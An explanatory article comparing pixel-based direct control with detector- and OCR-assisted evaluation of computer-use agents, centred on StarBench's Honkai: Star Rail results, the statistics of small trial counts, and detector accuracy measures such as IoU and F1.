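# Raw pixels or detector help: comparing the two ways of testing computer-use agents on graphical interfaces

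## What are direct control and tool-assisted perception?

A computer-use agent is an AI model, with software around it, that operates a computer through the windows, buttons and menus of its graphical interface. Someone gives it an instruction in ordinary language, such as "propose meeting dates by email", and the agent does the clicking and typing. Researchers test these agents in two main ways. Under direct control, the agent receives only a screenshot and must specify each keypress and the pixel coordinates of each click. In a tool-assisted regime, other software reports what is on the screen, turns a choice such as "use Skill on enemy 2" into a click, or does both. The same model can score very differently under the two regimes, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing which regime produced it.

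### The loop and the score

In both regimes the agent works in a loop. OpenAI's developer guide, *Computer use*, describes five steps: sending the model a task, inspecting the actions it returns, running them in order, sending back a screenshot of the result, and repeating until the model requests no more actions. The harness, which is the software around the model, executes the actions. It also supplies prompts and memory and converts coordinates. A typical action is click(300, 540), an example from *OSWORLD* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 369 desktop tasks.

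Sager, Meyer and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, write the simplest version of the agent's behaviour as

a_t ~ π(· | o_t, i)

At step t, the agent's policy π takes the instruction i and the current observation o_t and produces an action a_t. The observation shows only part of the computer's state. For example, a screenshot may show one window while dozens of processes run in the background. Most agents also keep some record of earlier steps. Direct control and tool-assisted perception differ in what o_t contains and in what the agent may return as a_t.

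Tests usually score only the end result. *OS-Omni* (Shen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 300 tasks across Windows, Linux, macOS, iOS, Android and the web, with a limit of 300 steps on most of them. When an agent stops, a script written for that task checks the resulting files, databases and settings. An agent that sends the right bank transfer twice fails, even if each click looked sensible. The success rate is the share of tasks that pass. Claude Opus 5.5 solved 200 of the 300, or 66.7%, compared with 76.5% for people.

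Sager and colleagues recommend this as the main measure, because one bad step can ruin a long task while barely changing a per-step average. The drawback is that a failed task scores zero whether the agent planned badly or planned well but clicked ten pixels off.

### One move, played both ways

A single move in a game shows how direct control and tool-assisted perception differ. *StarBench* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) tests both in *Honkai: Star Rail*, a turn-based game in which the player commands four characters against a group of enemies. A character can make a Basic Attack or use a stronger Skill, which takes a point from a pool the team shares. Suppose the right move is for Silver Wolf to use her Skill on one particular enemy.

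Under direct control, the model gets a screenshot of 1920 by 1080 pixels and no other description of the screen. It has to recognise the Skill button and see whether it is active, since the game disables it when the pool is empty. It also has to distinguish the enemy from the scenery and choose a pixel inside it. Then it returns the pixel's coordinates, say (1280, 520), and the keypress that confirms the move. The harness passes these to the operating system.

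The model also has to check whether the click worked. A missed click may produce no error message, only another screenshot in which the enemy's health is unchanged. The documentation for Anthropic's *computer use tool* includes a suggested prompt that instructs the model to take a screenshot after each step, check whether the outcome is right, and try again if it isn't.

Grounding is finding the screen position of the target an agent intends to act on. It turns "click the submit button" into click(x, y). A grounding error occurs when the agent chooses the right target but misses it, such as by clicking a rock beside the intended enemy in a game. If the agent accurately clicks the wrong enemy, the error is in its decision rather than its grounding.

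The harness causes some misses. Suppose it shrinks the screenshot to 960 by 540 before sending it to the model. The model correctly gives the target's position in the smaller image as (640, 260), and the harness must double both numbers before clicking. If it doesn't, the click lands far up and to the left, and in the log the miss looks like the model's error. Anthropic's *Best practices for computer and browser use with Claude* warns of a similar fault, in which the programming interface shrinks an oversized image but the harness still expects full-size coordinates. Macs create more opportunities for coordinate errors. *Tactile* (2026), which describes software for desktop agents, lists screenshot pixels, pixels scaled for high-density displays and global screen coordinates as three systems that agents commonly mix up.

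In tool-assisted perception, a detector processes the screenshot before the model chooses a move. A detector is a vision model that returns labelled boxes around the objects or controls in a picture. Zhang and colleagues used a detector called YOLOv8, tuned for each task on about 400 labelled images of battles. For every enemy, it returns a label and a bounding box, the upright rectangle that fits tightly around the object. Four numbers, such as (1200, 400, 160, 240), give the x and y coordinates of the box's top-left corner, its width and its height.

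OCR (optical character recognition) then reads the text in the image, such as "HP 43%" or the number of skill points left. The harness can add all this to the prompt as text. The buttons don't need to be detected because they don't move. A UI map, a fixed table of the screen positions of such controls, might list the Skill button at (1750, 950).

The model answers with a named action, a choice from a list. In StarBench this is a triple: character, move, target. Silver Wolf is character 2, Skill is move 1, and enemies have the numbers 4 to 8, so Silver Wolf's Skill on enemy 5 is (2, 1, 5). Software looks up enemy 5's box and clicks its centre:

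(1200 + 160/2, 400 + 240/2) = (1280, 520)

This is the same pixel as before, but this time the model did not have to work it out. The model can still choose a bad move or an illegal one, such as a Skill with no points left. Even a good choice can fail if the detector has put the box around the wrong thing.

### Help from pixels and help from the program

A detector and OCR infer the screen's contents from pixels. They need only the picture, so they work on a game or a remote desktop as well as on a web page, but their output can be wrong.

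Other help comes from the program itself, usually through the accessibility tree. This is the list of controls, with names and positions, that an operating system or browser exposes to screen readers (software that reads the screen aloud to blind users). Xie and colleagues cut each entry down to a tag, name, text, position and size, so one might be "button, Save, at (300, 540), 80 by 30". On web pages, agents can also use the HTML source and the DOM, the browser's live tree of everything on the page.

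Data of this kind gives names and positions without any guesswork about pixels, but it may leave things out. *Trained on What Screen Readers Cannot Read* (2026) matched clicks that a dataset had stored as bare coordinates to the elements underneath them. About 18% landed on an element that was neither marked as clickable in the tree nor enclosed by a clickable element. The data can also contain information that a person looking at the screen does not have. Sager and colleagues point out that a page's source may list the items in a closed drop-down menu, or label a blank field "flight-from". An agent that reads the source avoids the clicking problem but also gets this extra information.

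The UI map fits neither group. Somebody measured the positions in advance, and they stay right until an update moves a button.

Set-of-marks is a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn on it, so the agent can answer "7" instead of giving coordinates. The term covers boxes from any source. Xie and colleagues drew theirs from the accessibility tree, while other systems use a detector, which Sager and colleagues describe as more flexible and often imprecise. Agents in two papers that both report "set-of-marks" results may therefore have received quite different help. A tester who wants to rule out detector mistakes altogether can use oracle perception, which gives the agent the true state of the screen or program, such as the exact square of every piece in a chess program.

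*ComponentBench* (Guan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the same task under several regimes. In one example, a web page shows three similar tables, Orders, Invoices and Payouts. The agent must filter only Invoices, to late payments in euros, and press that table's own Apply button. In the "Pixel" mode, it gets a screenshot and answers in coordinates. In the set-of-marks mode, it gets a screenshot with numbered elements and answers with an element's ID. In the accessibility-tree mode, it gets a plain screenshot plus the tree as text, and answers with an ID. The harness, the limit of 20 steps and the final check are the same in all three. This is a matched comparison, meaning a test of two regimes with the same model, tasks, starting states, budgets and scoring.

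### From page source to pixels

Early agents mostly read HTML or similar data and picked from listed elements, often with actions their designers had tailored to the task. One reason was that this data could greatly improve performance. CC-Net, a 2022 agent, reached human-level accuracy on MiniWob++, a set of more than a hundred small browser tasks, when it had both screenshots and the DOM. Without the DOM, its performance fell by 75%.

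*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) showed that this dependence was avoidable. Its agent, Pix2Act, received only pixels as input and acted through generic mouse and keyboard actions. On 59 MiniWob++ tasks, it outscored human crowdworkers and did about as well as CC-Net did when CC-Net had access to the DOM. Most of the gain came from earlier training in which the underlying model learned to reconstruct simplified HTML from partly masked screenshots. Among versions that learned only from human demonstrations, that training raised the score from 17.1 to 66.5 out of 100.

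Pix2Act achieved this result on MiniWob++ screens of only 160 by 210 pixels, where it chose among 1,024 click positions on a 32 by 32 grid. A full desktop screen has about two million pixels. On WebShop, a simulated shop with larger pages and far more text, Pix2Act trailed the best models that read HTML.

General-purpose models took longer to learn to locate points on a screen. In October 2024 the programmer Simon Willison noted on his weblog that Claude 3.5 Sonnet could return the coordinates of a point in a screenshot, which earlier Anthropic and OpenAI models could not do. In OSWORLD, from the same year, the best screenshot-only agent solved under 6% of the tasks, and the best agent with an accessibility tree solved about 12%. Xie and colleagues nevertheless argued that screenshots alone should eventually be the standard.

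The survey by Sager and colleagues covers 87 agents from this period, up to 2024, and sorts their actions into four types:

- **Mouse, touch and keyboard:** the agent gives coordinates and keys, as in click(x, y).
- **Direct UI access:** the agent selects a listed element by its identifier, as in click(id=search).
- **Task-tailored actions:** one command stands for a whole routine, such as "send email".
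- **Executable code:** the agent writes a script, and an interpreter runs it.

Direct UI access was the most common way for agents to act. Despite its name, it belongs with the assisted regimes rather than direct control, because the agent never gives a coordinate. Screenshots had become the most common input by 2024, but many agents that used them still acted by choosing elements from a list. Sager and colleagues regarded this as a stopgap that would become unnecessary as agents got better at pointing.

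Benchmark designers have since moved in that direction. Shen and colleagues ran all their main experiments from screenshots alone. *GUITAR-Bench* (2026), which tests how well agents find planted bugs in software, also allows only screenshots and pixel coordinates. Commercial practice is more mixed. OpenAI offers developers one set of tools for screenshots with mouse and keyboard, and another for reading a page's text and using its controls.

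### The case for each regime

The main argument for direct control is that it lets testers try an agent on any program a person can see and operate with a mouse and keyboard, even if the program exposes no data about itself. Many programs expose none, and Shaw and colleagues mention heavily scripted web pages, sandboxed environments and phone apps that hide their structure from outside software. Shen and colleagues favored direct control because screenshots exist on all six of their platforms, while accessibility trees vary from one application to the next. Direct control also spares the tester from building and maintaining a detector, and it tests the agent on the whole job that a person does at the screen.

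The weakness of direct control is that a score of zero doesn't show why a model failed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of the Ultimate, a powerful move that a character can make once its energy is full. A model may reason correctly that now is the time to use it, fail to hit the button, and get no more credit than a model with no idea what to do. With named actions, the first model would make the move. Assistance is useful because it lets researchers studying planning or strategy measure a model's decisions separately from its clicking.

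The separation is imperfect, though. OCR text supplies numbers the model might have misread, and the list of named actions shows it which moves exist. A model that had never noticed the Ultimate button would learn about it from the list.

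## What did StarBench find when it ran the same tasks both ways?

Zhang and colleagues built StarBench, published in October 2025, to test a model's decisions separately from its clicking. Across five boss fights in *Honkai: Star Rail*, GPT-4o-mini won none of its 40 battles under direct control and 36 of 40 with tool assistance. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models could not turn what they saw into accurate clicks, which is probably true of the models they tested. But even with software handling the clicks, 23 of those 36 wins appeared only when the harness also supplied the screen's text, so bad clicking can't be the whole explanation.

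### The eight battles

The agents played in the real game client. Each agent had eight trials per task, always with the same team of characters. Zhang and colleagues fixed the graphics settings and left half a second between inputs.

Five of the eight tasks are boss fights from a mode called Echo of War. The agent either beats the boss or doesn't, so the main result is a success rate. Zhang and colleagues also count the decisions an agent needs to win and add up a reward over its actions. Half of the reward depends on the team's health, including whether the agent heals in time, and half on the damage it deals.

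The other three tasks have graded scores, and all three depend on action value, the game's clock for turns. In Memory of Chaos the clock divides the battle into cycles. The first lasts 150 units and each later one 100, and the score is the number of cycles left in the agent's budget. The number of cycles it has used is

C_used = 1{AV ≥ 150} + max(0, ⌊(AV − 150)/100⌋)

Here AV is the action value spent so far, and the first term is 1 once AV reaches 150 and 0 before that. A team that wins at an AV of 380 has used 1 + 2 = 3 cycles. Pure Fiction gives points for the enemies a team eliminates within 450 AV. Apocalyptic Shadow uses the game's own score, which combines damage to the boss with a bonus for leftover time.

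As with Silver Wolf's Skill, the agent aims each click itself under direct control, while in the assisted regime it names the move and software does the clicking. The model can also receive text from the OCR program, PaddleOCR, that shows when a move is ready. Zhang and colleagues ran the boss fights with and without this text. Without it, the model has to read the same numbers off the picture.

The three models, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, all date from 2024, and two were budget models at the time. Their scores don't indicate what models can do in 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 solved two thirds of OS-Omni from screenshots alone, which requires being able to click buttons accurately. StarBench is still worth examining closely because it keeps the battles the same while changing the interface, and because its results are easy to overinterpret.

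### The results

Under direct control, the three models fought 120 boss battles and won none. The table shows the number of wins out of eight trials in the assisted regime, with and without OCR. The random policy picks each legal move with equal probability.

| Boss | GPT-4o-mini, no OCR | GPT-4o-mini, OCR | Claude, no OCR | Claude, OCR | Gemini, no OCR | Gemini, OCR | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
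| Cocolia | 5 | 8 | 5 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Phantylia | 3 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Swarm King | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Theater | 2 | 8 | 3 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Feixiao | 2 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| All 40 trials | 13 | 36 | 13 | 30 | 1 | 3 | 2 |

GPT-4o-mini and Claude each went from no wins to 13 when they could name their moves and have software click for them, and then to 36 and 30 when they also received the text. Gemini won only three battles with all of this help, against two for the random policy. Perfect clicking would therefore not have fixed Gemini's results under direct control, since it did little better than the random policy even when software clicked for it.

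Zhang and colleagues also recorded ten people, from complete novices to players with more than 200 hours in the game. They won 90% or 100% of their battles against each boss, and 94% on average. With OCR, GPT-4o-mini won 90% of its battles. Against Cocolia it needed about as many decisions as the people did, 31.4 on average compared with 30.3. Against the Swarm King it won only half its battles, and its wins took 70.8 decisions, compared with 52.4 for people.

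Prompting also had a large effect on GPT-4o-mini's score, even within one regime. Zhang and colleagues tried two common techniques on the model in the assisted regime. ReAct has the model alternate written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion has it criticise its own play. Both made it worse, cutting its wins from 36 to 23 with ReAct and 24 with Reflexion. Either drop is more than half as large as the one from removing OCR.

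In the three graded modes, the auto-battle function in *Honkai: Star Rail* is an awkward comparison for the assisted models. It plays the team's turns by simple rules, such as using most Ultimates as soon as they are ready.

| Player | Memory of Chaos (cycles left) | Pure Fiction (points) | Apocalyptic Shadow (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of the three models, direct control | failed | 0 | 0 |
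| GPT-4o-mini, assisted | 16 | 7,246 | 2,804 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, assisted | 16 | 7,235 | 2,833 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, assisted | failed | 1,780 | 476 |
| People | 17 | 7,560 | 3,240 |
| Auto-battle | 18 | 7,120 | 3,202 |

Auto-battle beats all the assisted models in Memory of Chaos and Apocalyptic Shadow, and in Pure Fiction it trails GPT-4o-mini and Claude by less than 2%. It even finishes Memory of Chaos with one more cycle left than the average person. A high assisted score in these modes is therefore limited evidence of good strategy, since auto-battle gets about the same result with a short list of fixed rules. StarBench reports no auto-battle result for the boss fights, where the assisted models look strongest, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o-mini's 36 wins there took more skill than auto-battle has.

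### Were the zeros a failure to locate targets?

Zhang and colleagues attribute the direct-control failures to poor grounding, which they also call a localisation deficit, because the battles and the scoring stayed the same and only the interface changed. They report that in most cases the models clicked on parts of the battle scene that were not targets, so the game used its default target, and the models kept using the Basic Attack on the leftmost enemy and never used a Skill.

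The description is plausible, and the jump from 0 to 13 wins out of 40 for both GPT-4o-mini and Claude supports it. If the interface made no difference, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 10,000 comparisons. So something in the assisted interface, even without OCR, removed an obstacle.

Even with software doing all the clicking, GPT-4o-mini and Claude each still failed in 27 of 40 trials. When they were also given OCR text, GPT-4o-mini gained 23 wins and Claude 17. Better clicking can't explain those gains, because the models weren't clicking. StarBench reports that, without OCR, models misread or overlooked small text such as a character's health, and so failed to use a healing Ultimate when the team was close to death. A model that has trouble reading the screen would have the same trouble under direct control.

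The 36 wins can't be divided into 13 for help with clicking and 23 for help with reading, because the split depends on which help is added first. Suppose Zhang and colleagues had added the text first and left the clicking to the model. If the model had still won nothing, adding named actions would then have brought all 36 wins. If it had won ten, named actions would have brought 26. They did not test text with direct clicking, so the result is unknown, though testing every combination of information and action would show it. The results fit a model that needs both kinds of help for most of its wins, in which case there is no correct way to divide those wins between the two.

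Besides replacing clicks with named actions, the assisted setup also gives the model information about how the game works. The observation includes a mask of the currently legal moves, and the triple has a slot for the target, which shows the model that an attack has one. Software handles the sequence of inputs the game expects. A model under direct control has to know all of this or work it out from the screen, and Zhang and colleagues gave it no "semantic hints".

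Another agent shows how much ignorance of the controls can hurt an agent's performance in this game. *Lumine* (Tan, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter model to play *Genshin Impact*, a real-time action game, from raw pixels with keyboard and mouse. With no further training, the model finished the first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail* entirely under direct control. It took seven hours, compared with about 4.7 for people new to the game.

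In combat, the agent struggled mostly with the rules of the interface. On a PC, Q is the Basic Attack, E is the Skill, and the keys 1 to 4 trigger the four characters' Ultimates. Some of these keys overlap with those of *Genshin Impact*, so the agent often pressed something useful. It reliably told allies from enemies, but it didn't understand that a Skill may require the player to choose a target after pressing E, or that the player must confirm an Ultimate with the spacebar. In the chapter's final boss fight, it lost its whole team several times because of these misunderstandings, then lowered the difficulty and won narrowly.

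The comparison is loose, because Tan and colleagues' agent had learned from 1,731 hours of human play in the related game, and StarBench uses different boss fights. But it suggests another explanation for the StarBench failures. A player on a PC can start a Skill with one key, without finding the Skill button. A model that "never uses the Skill" may have failed to locate the button or may not know about the key, and the final score is the same either way. Named actions remove both problems, because the model only has to choose "move 1" for Skill and software carries out the input.

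Zhang and colleagues don't say which version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet they tested. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists one from June 2024 and one from October 2024. The October version was released with Anthropic's computer-use tool, and Willison found that it could return coordinates, which earlier Anthropic models could not. Zhang and colleagues cite the June announcement, *Introducing Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, but this hardly settles which version they used, since people often cite the first announcement of a model. If they tested the June version, the zero is unsurprising.

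The October version could click on controls in this game. Hu, Ouyang and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn of GUI Agent*, gave it 20 tasks in 12 programs and websites and judged 16 successful. Two of those were in *Honkai: Star Rail*. In one, the model opened a menu, bought ten random draws for new characters, and repeatedly clicked a small skip arrow to get through the animations. In the other, it set up a routine battle, raised the number of rounds to six, and clicked the auto-battle icon, a small unlabelled symbol near the pause button.

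The task was easy in one respect, because the instructions named almost every button in order and described the auto-battle icon's shape and place, leaving the model little to decide. In *Hearthstone*, a card game with a busy, illustrated board, the model came closer to what StarBench demands. It picked its hero's special power, worked out which enemy card the power would destroy, and clicked that card. This was one turn in one demonstration, so it doesn't establish a success rate, but it is evidence against treating Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores of zero as proof that the model family could not point at a target in a game.

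Hu and colleagues' example also makes the auto-battle scores look stranger. An agent that could click that one icon, and was allowed to, would have outscored every assisted model in Memory of Chaos without making another decision.

### Ten bad outputs in a row

StarBench does not report click accuracy, meaning how often a direct-control agent hit the button or enemy it meant to hit, and how far off its misses were. Of the measurements missing from the paper, this would be the most useful. Zhang and colleagues could have estimated it from the positions of the buttons, the detector's boxes and the model's stated intention. Without it, the only evidence for a "localisation deficit" is their description of typical failures and the difference between final scores.

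The rules for stopping a battle early make the scores even harder to interpret, because they count different mistakes in the two regimes. Under direct control, an episode ends as a failure when the agent makes ten attempts in a row without a valid action on a control it needs. Zhang and colleagues give clicks in the wrong region and empty outputs as examples. In the assisted regime, an episode ends after ten consecutive invalid triples, such as an order to use a Skill when the team has no skill points. An assisted agent doesn't choose where to click, so missed clicks can't end its episode.

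A little arithmetic shows how harsh the direct-control rule can be. Suppose each move needs one successful click, and an agent hits with probability p on every attempt, independently of the others. It misses ten times in a row with probability (1 − p)^10. At p = 0.2 this is about 0.107. Beating Cocolia takes about 30 moves, so the chance of getting through them all without a stop is

(1 − 0.107)^30 ≈ 0.03

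At p = 0.5 the same calculation gives 97%. An agent that hits one time in five would therefore score close to zero however well it chose its moves, as would an agent that never hits anything. The real agents' errors were surely not independent, because a model that misjudges a position once will often misjudge it again, which makes long runs of misses more likely.

This rule seems to have produced some of the zeros. Under direct control, all three models scored exactly 0 in both Apocalyptic Shadow, which gives credit for damage to the boss, and Pure Fiction, where eliminating a single enemy should earn something. Those scores are hard to reconcile with agents that kept landing Basic Attacks on the leftmost enemy. Perhaps the harness stopped those episodes early, or entered zero for any episode that it stopped. If so, the models failed to play these modes at all rather than playing them badly,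 and an empty or malformed reply could have caused that as easily as a misplaced click.

Three models scored zero under direct control, so their scores can't be used to work out which is better at it. One might have come close to winning while another had no chance. With detector help, two of the three played far better than the third, a difference that doesn't appear in their direct-control scores.

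The reward could have helped here because it adds up credit action by action, but in practice it seems to describe mainly the wins. Without OCR, Gemini beat Cocolia in one of eight trials, yet its average reward is 67.1 out of 100, with a spread of zero. If losses earn close to nothing, as they do elsewhere in the results, an average over all eight trials would be far lower. Under direct control, the rewards range from 0.0 to 0.14 on the same scale. In most fights they are slightly above the random policy's, but the differences are too small to rank models reliably.

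### What eight trials can establish

Eight trials per boss is a small number, and the usual formula for a margin of error breaks down on it. That formula comes from the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results follow a bell curve. For a success rate p̂ in n trials, the 95% interval is

p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n)

With no wins in eight, p̂ and the margin of error are both 0, so the formula implies complete certainty that the model can never win. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that evaluations of language models rarely meet the theorem's conditions, and recommends other methods. It also finds that bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the observed results, perform poorly. In this case, resampling eight zeros always gives eight zeros, so the bootstrap interval would also have zero width.

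An exact interval starts from a simpler fact. A model with a true win rate p loses eight battles in a row with probability (1 − p)^8. The upper end of the 95% interval is the value of p at which this probability falls to 2.5%:

p = 1 − 0.025^(1/8) ≈ 0.37

So a model that wins 0 of 8 battles could still have a true win rate of up to about 37%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every win rate as equally likely gives a similar limit, about 34%. StarBench's zero for a single boss therefore does not rule out a model that would beat that boss in one battle out of three.

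Pooling the results for all five bosses gives a tighter upper limit on the win rate. If the rate were the same against every boss, 0 wins in 40 attempts would put the limit at about 9%. The assisted results show that the bosses differ in difficulty, so the 9% is best read as a limit on the average win rate across them. That is still low enough to conclude that these models did very badly under direct control in this setup.

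Comparisons between conditions need the same care. GPT-4o-mini beat Cocolia in all eight battles with OCR and in five of eight without it. Zhang and colleagues cite this drop, from 100% to 62.5%, as one sign of what OCR adds. But if OCR made no difference, all three losses would still fall in the same condition one time in five by chance, far above the usual one-in-twenty threshold for statistical significance.

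By that standard, an assisted model must win at least five of eight fights against a boss for its result to differ clearly from zero wins under direct control. GPT-4o-mini beat the Swarm King four times with full assistance and never under direct control, a difference that could arise by chance about 8% of the time. Without OCR, Cocolia is the only boss against which any model's result meets that standard.

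The pooled differences are much firmer. GPT-4o-mini won 36 of 40 fights with OCR and 13 without, a gap that would arise by chance less than once in a million times. Claude won 30 with OCR and 13 without, which would happen by chance about three times in 10,000. So the text mattered, even though the Cocolia result alone can't show it. The evidence that GPT-4o-mini is better than Claude is weaker. Two equally good players would differ by as much as 36 wins to 30 about 14% of the time, so the fully assisted boss fights do not establish which is better.

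Some of the printed averages can't be right. Against the Swarm King without OCR, GPT-4o-mini won once, but its number of decisions until victory is given as 128.0 ± 18.5, and a single win has no spread. Claude also won once there, but its average is given as 134.2 decisions, and a single win takes a whole number of decisions. The win counts don't depend on these figures, but comparisons of speed do. Those comparisons are unreliable anyway because an agent that rarely wins is timed only on its best battles.

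### Letting the agent ask for help

StarBench also ran a test, only in the assisted regime, in which the agent could ask for brief guidance before a trial or go straight into battle. With this option, GPT-4o-mini won 32 of its 40 boss fights, compared with 36 without it. Claude's wins rose from 30 to 34 and Gemini's from 3 to 4. Claude overtook GPT-4o-mini, but chance could easily produce changes of this size.

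Zhang and colleagues report much bigger benefits by another measure. For each trial with a request for help, they subtract the agent's score in the previous trial from its score in that one, then average the differences. One weakness of this measure is that, in the boss fights, models usually asked for help only after losing. An agent that has just had a bad trial will tend to do better in the next one whether or not it gets advice.

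The Pure Fiction figure has a more basic problem, because it does not fit its own formula. GPT-4o-mini asked for help before every trial, and its average gain per request is reported as 10,800 points. When an agent asks every time, the seven differences between its eight trials add up to its last score minus its first. An average of 10,800 would mean a rise of 75,600 points from the first trial to the last, but the model's scores in these trials averaged 10,280. Zhang and colleagues must not have used the formula they give, so no sound number supports the claim that asking brings large gains in this mode.

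### Running it again

StarBench runs on a live commercial game, and Zhang and colleagues warn that variable frame timing and unreliable inputs may prevent exact reproduction of the experiment. They are working on an emulator that replays recorded battles with fixed screens.

Model retirements are a bigger obstacle. Anthropic retired both versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from its own platforms on October 28, 2025, the same month StarBench appeared, and requests to them there now fail. Google's *Model versions and lifecycle* gives September 24, 2025 as the retirement date for the version of Gemini 1.5 Flash released a year earlier. Researchers can still run the missing condition, text with direct clicking, on newer models, but how many of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 30 wins depended on the clicking help will probably remain unknown.

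## How much of an assisted score belongs to the tools?

An assisted score measures a model and its tools together, and changing the tools can change it a lot. Lu, Dhome-Casanova and colleagues report an extreme case in *OmniParser V2*. GPT-4o alone scored 0.8 out of 100 on ScreenSpot Pro, a test of finding small targets in high-resolution screenshots. With OmniParser V2, a program that lists the controls in a screenshot, it scored 39.6. Almost all of that score depended on the parser, but GPT-4o still had to choose the right item from the list, so the score doesn't belong to the parser alone.

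Testers cannot subtract a fixed share of an assisted score to account for the tools, but they can measure how often a tool is wrong and how much the same model's score changes when they switch tools.

*OmniParser for Pure Vision Based GUI Agent* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes the first version of OmniParser. A detector trained on about 67,000 screenshots of web pages draws boxes around icons and buttons, and an OCR module draws boxes around text. Software merges the two sets, removes boxes that overlap by more than 90%, and numbers the rest. Another model then writes a short description of each icon, such as "Microsoft Outlook, an email application". The agent's model receives the numbered screenshot with the text and descriptions, and outputs the number of a box.

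On ScreenSpot, an easier predecessor of ScreenSpot Pro, Lu and colleagues changed these parts one at a time. GPT-4V scored 16.2% on its own, 58.4% when the general-purpose detector Grounding DINO supplied the boxes, 68.7% when the prompt also included the text and icon descriptions, and 73.0% when OmniParser's own detector replaced Grounding DINO. The model was the same in all four tests, so the last two gains, totaling more than 14 points, came entirely from better tools.

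### How the tools go wrong

A detector can miss a control, which leaves it off the agent's list, or mistake decoration for a control, which may lead the agent to waste a step clicking on it. *TargetFinder* (Ben Akouche, Nancel and colleagues, 2026) found both faults in OmniParser on desktop programs. One likely cause is OmniParser's training data, which came only from web pages.

A detector can also merge two things into one box. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the agent had to click the bold word "MORE", but the OCR module drew one box around a larger block of text instead of boxing the word by itself. The software clicks the centre of whichever box the model chooses, and this centre lay outside the link, so GPT-4V could not have succeeded by choosing that box.

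The labels can also be wrong. Another task asked for "More information", which was behind an icon of three dots. OmniParser boxed the icon correctly but described it as "a loading or buffering indicator". Its description model receives only the cropped icon, and three dots can mean either. In a third example, the screen showed seven alarms, each with its own switch, and OmniParser listed seven nearly identical switches. GPT-4V picked the wrong one for the 7:30 alarm.

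OCR has most trouble with small or stylised text. *Android in the Wild* (Rawles, Li and colleagues, 2023) used OCR to describe phone screens and reported that it misidentified some characters and grouped some blocks of text badly. Mistakes like these are easy to blame on the model. If OCR reads "HP 13%" as "HP 73%" in a battle, a sensible model will decide not to heal, and the decision will look foolish in the log.

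A UI map requires no recognition, but it works only if nothing moves. For example, the Skill button is at (1750, 950) on a 1920 by 1080 pixel screen. If someone drags the game window 100 pixels to the left, every entry in the map is wrong by 100 pixels. If the game runs at 1280 by 720 and the layout shrinks in proportion, the button moves to about (1167, 633), and a click at the mapped position lands outside the picture.

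Program updates are harder to correct for, because they can rearrange the controls. Rawles and colleagues trained an agent on Android versions 10 to 12 and tested it on version 13. It got 63.2% of actions right, compared with 73.1% on versions it had seen. That agent could at least respond to the new screen, which a fixed table of positions cannot do.

Accessibility data avoids detector mistakes but has gaps of its own. *Tactile* describes controls that have a role but no name, and custom-built views that appear as one large container with nothing useful inside. *ScaleCUA* (2025), a project that collected training data for agents, found that the accessibility tree for System Settings on macOS left out the controls in the right-hand pane, so the project used OmniParser to recover them. Ben Akouche and colleagues warn that inconsistent display scaling can also make a control's reported position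 differ from its actual one.

### Measuring a detector

To count a detector's mistakes, a tester first has to decide when a predicted box is close enough to a real control. The usual measure is intersection-over-union, or IoU:

IoU = area where the two boxes overlap / total area they cover together

Suppose a Save button is 80 pixels wide and 30 high, and the detector returns a box of the same size but 20 pixels too far right. The boxes overlap by 60 × 30 = 1,800 square pixels. Together they cover 2,400 + 2,400 − 1,800 = 3,000, so the IoU is 1,800 / 3,000 = 0.6. Testers commonly accept a match at 0.5 or above, so this box would pass.

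Precision is the share of predicted boxes that match a real control, and recall is the share of real controls that have a matching box. If a toolbar has ten controls and the detector returns eight boxes, six of which match, its precision is 6/8 = 0.75 and its recall is 6/10 = 0.6. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.75 × 0.6 / 1.35 ≈ 0.67

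These measures don't quite show whether an agent could use the boxes. If the box for the Save button is 30 pixels off to one side, the IoU falls to 1,500/3,300, or about 0.45, and the tester counts the button as missed. But a click at the box's centre would still land on the button, which extends 40 pixels to either side of its own centre. The tester would also count a button as found if its box were perfectly placed but had a misleading label.

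A perfect F1 is also unrealistic, because people disagree about where controls begin and end. Ben Akouche and colleagues had three people relabel 15 screenshots using the same written rules as the original annotator. Their labels had an average F1 of 0.93 against the original ones.

### Word, Excel and PowerPoint

The best-known detectors fall far below that level on office software. *GUI-360°* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, November 2025) presents a dataset of more than 1.2 million recorded steps in Word, Excel and PowerPoint. The tasks came from help pages, forums and search queries, and an automated agent carried them out. At each step, the software saved the screenshot and the accessibility data from Windows.

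In one test, screen parsing, a model receives a plain screenshot and must list every control a user could operate, with its name and bounding box. The accessibility data is the answer key, and a match requires an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. The table shows averages over the screenshots.

| Model | Precision | Recall | F1 | Recall in Excel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OmniParser v2 | 0.41 | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.22 |
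| o3 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| GPT-5 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 |

OmniParser v2 did much better than the general models, but overall it missed more than half of the controls, and more than half of its boxes matched no control. Its recall was 0.53 in Word and 0.59 in PowerPoint. Excel was the hardest, with about 410 controls per screenshot compared with 79 in Word and 64 in PowerPoint. Most of the extra controls are probably spreadsheet cells. Missing a cell does less harm than missing a button, since an agent can reach a cell with the keyboard.

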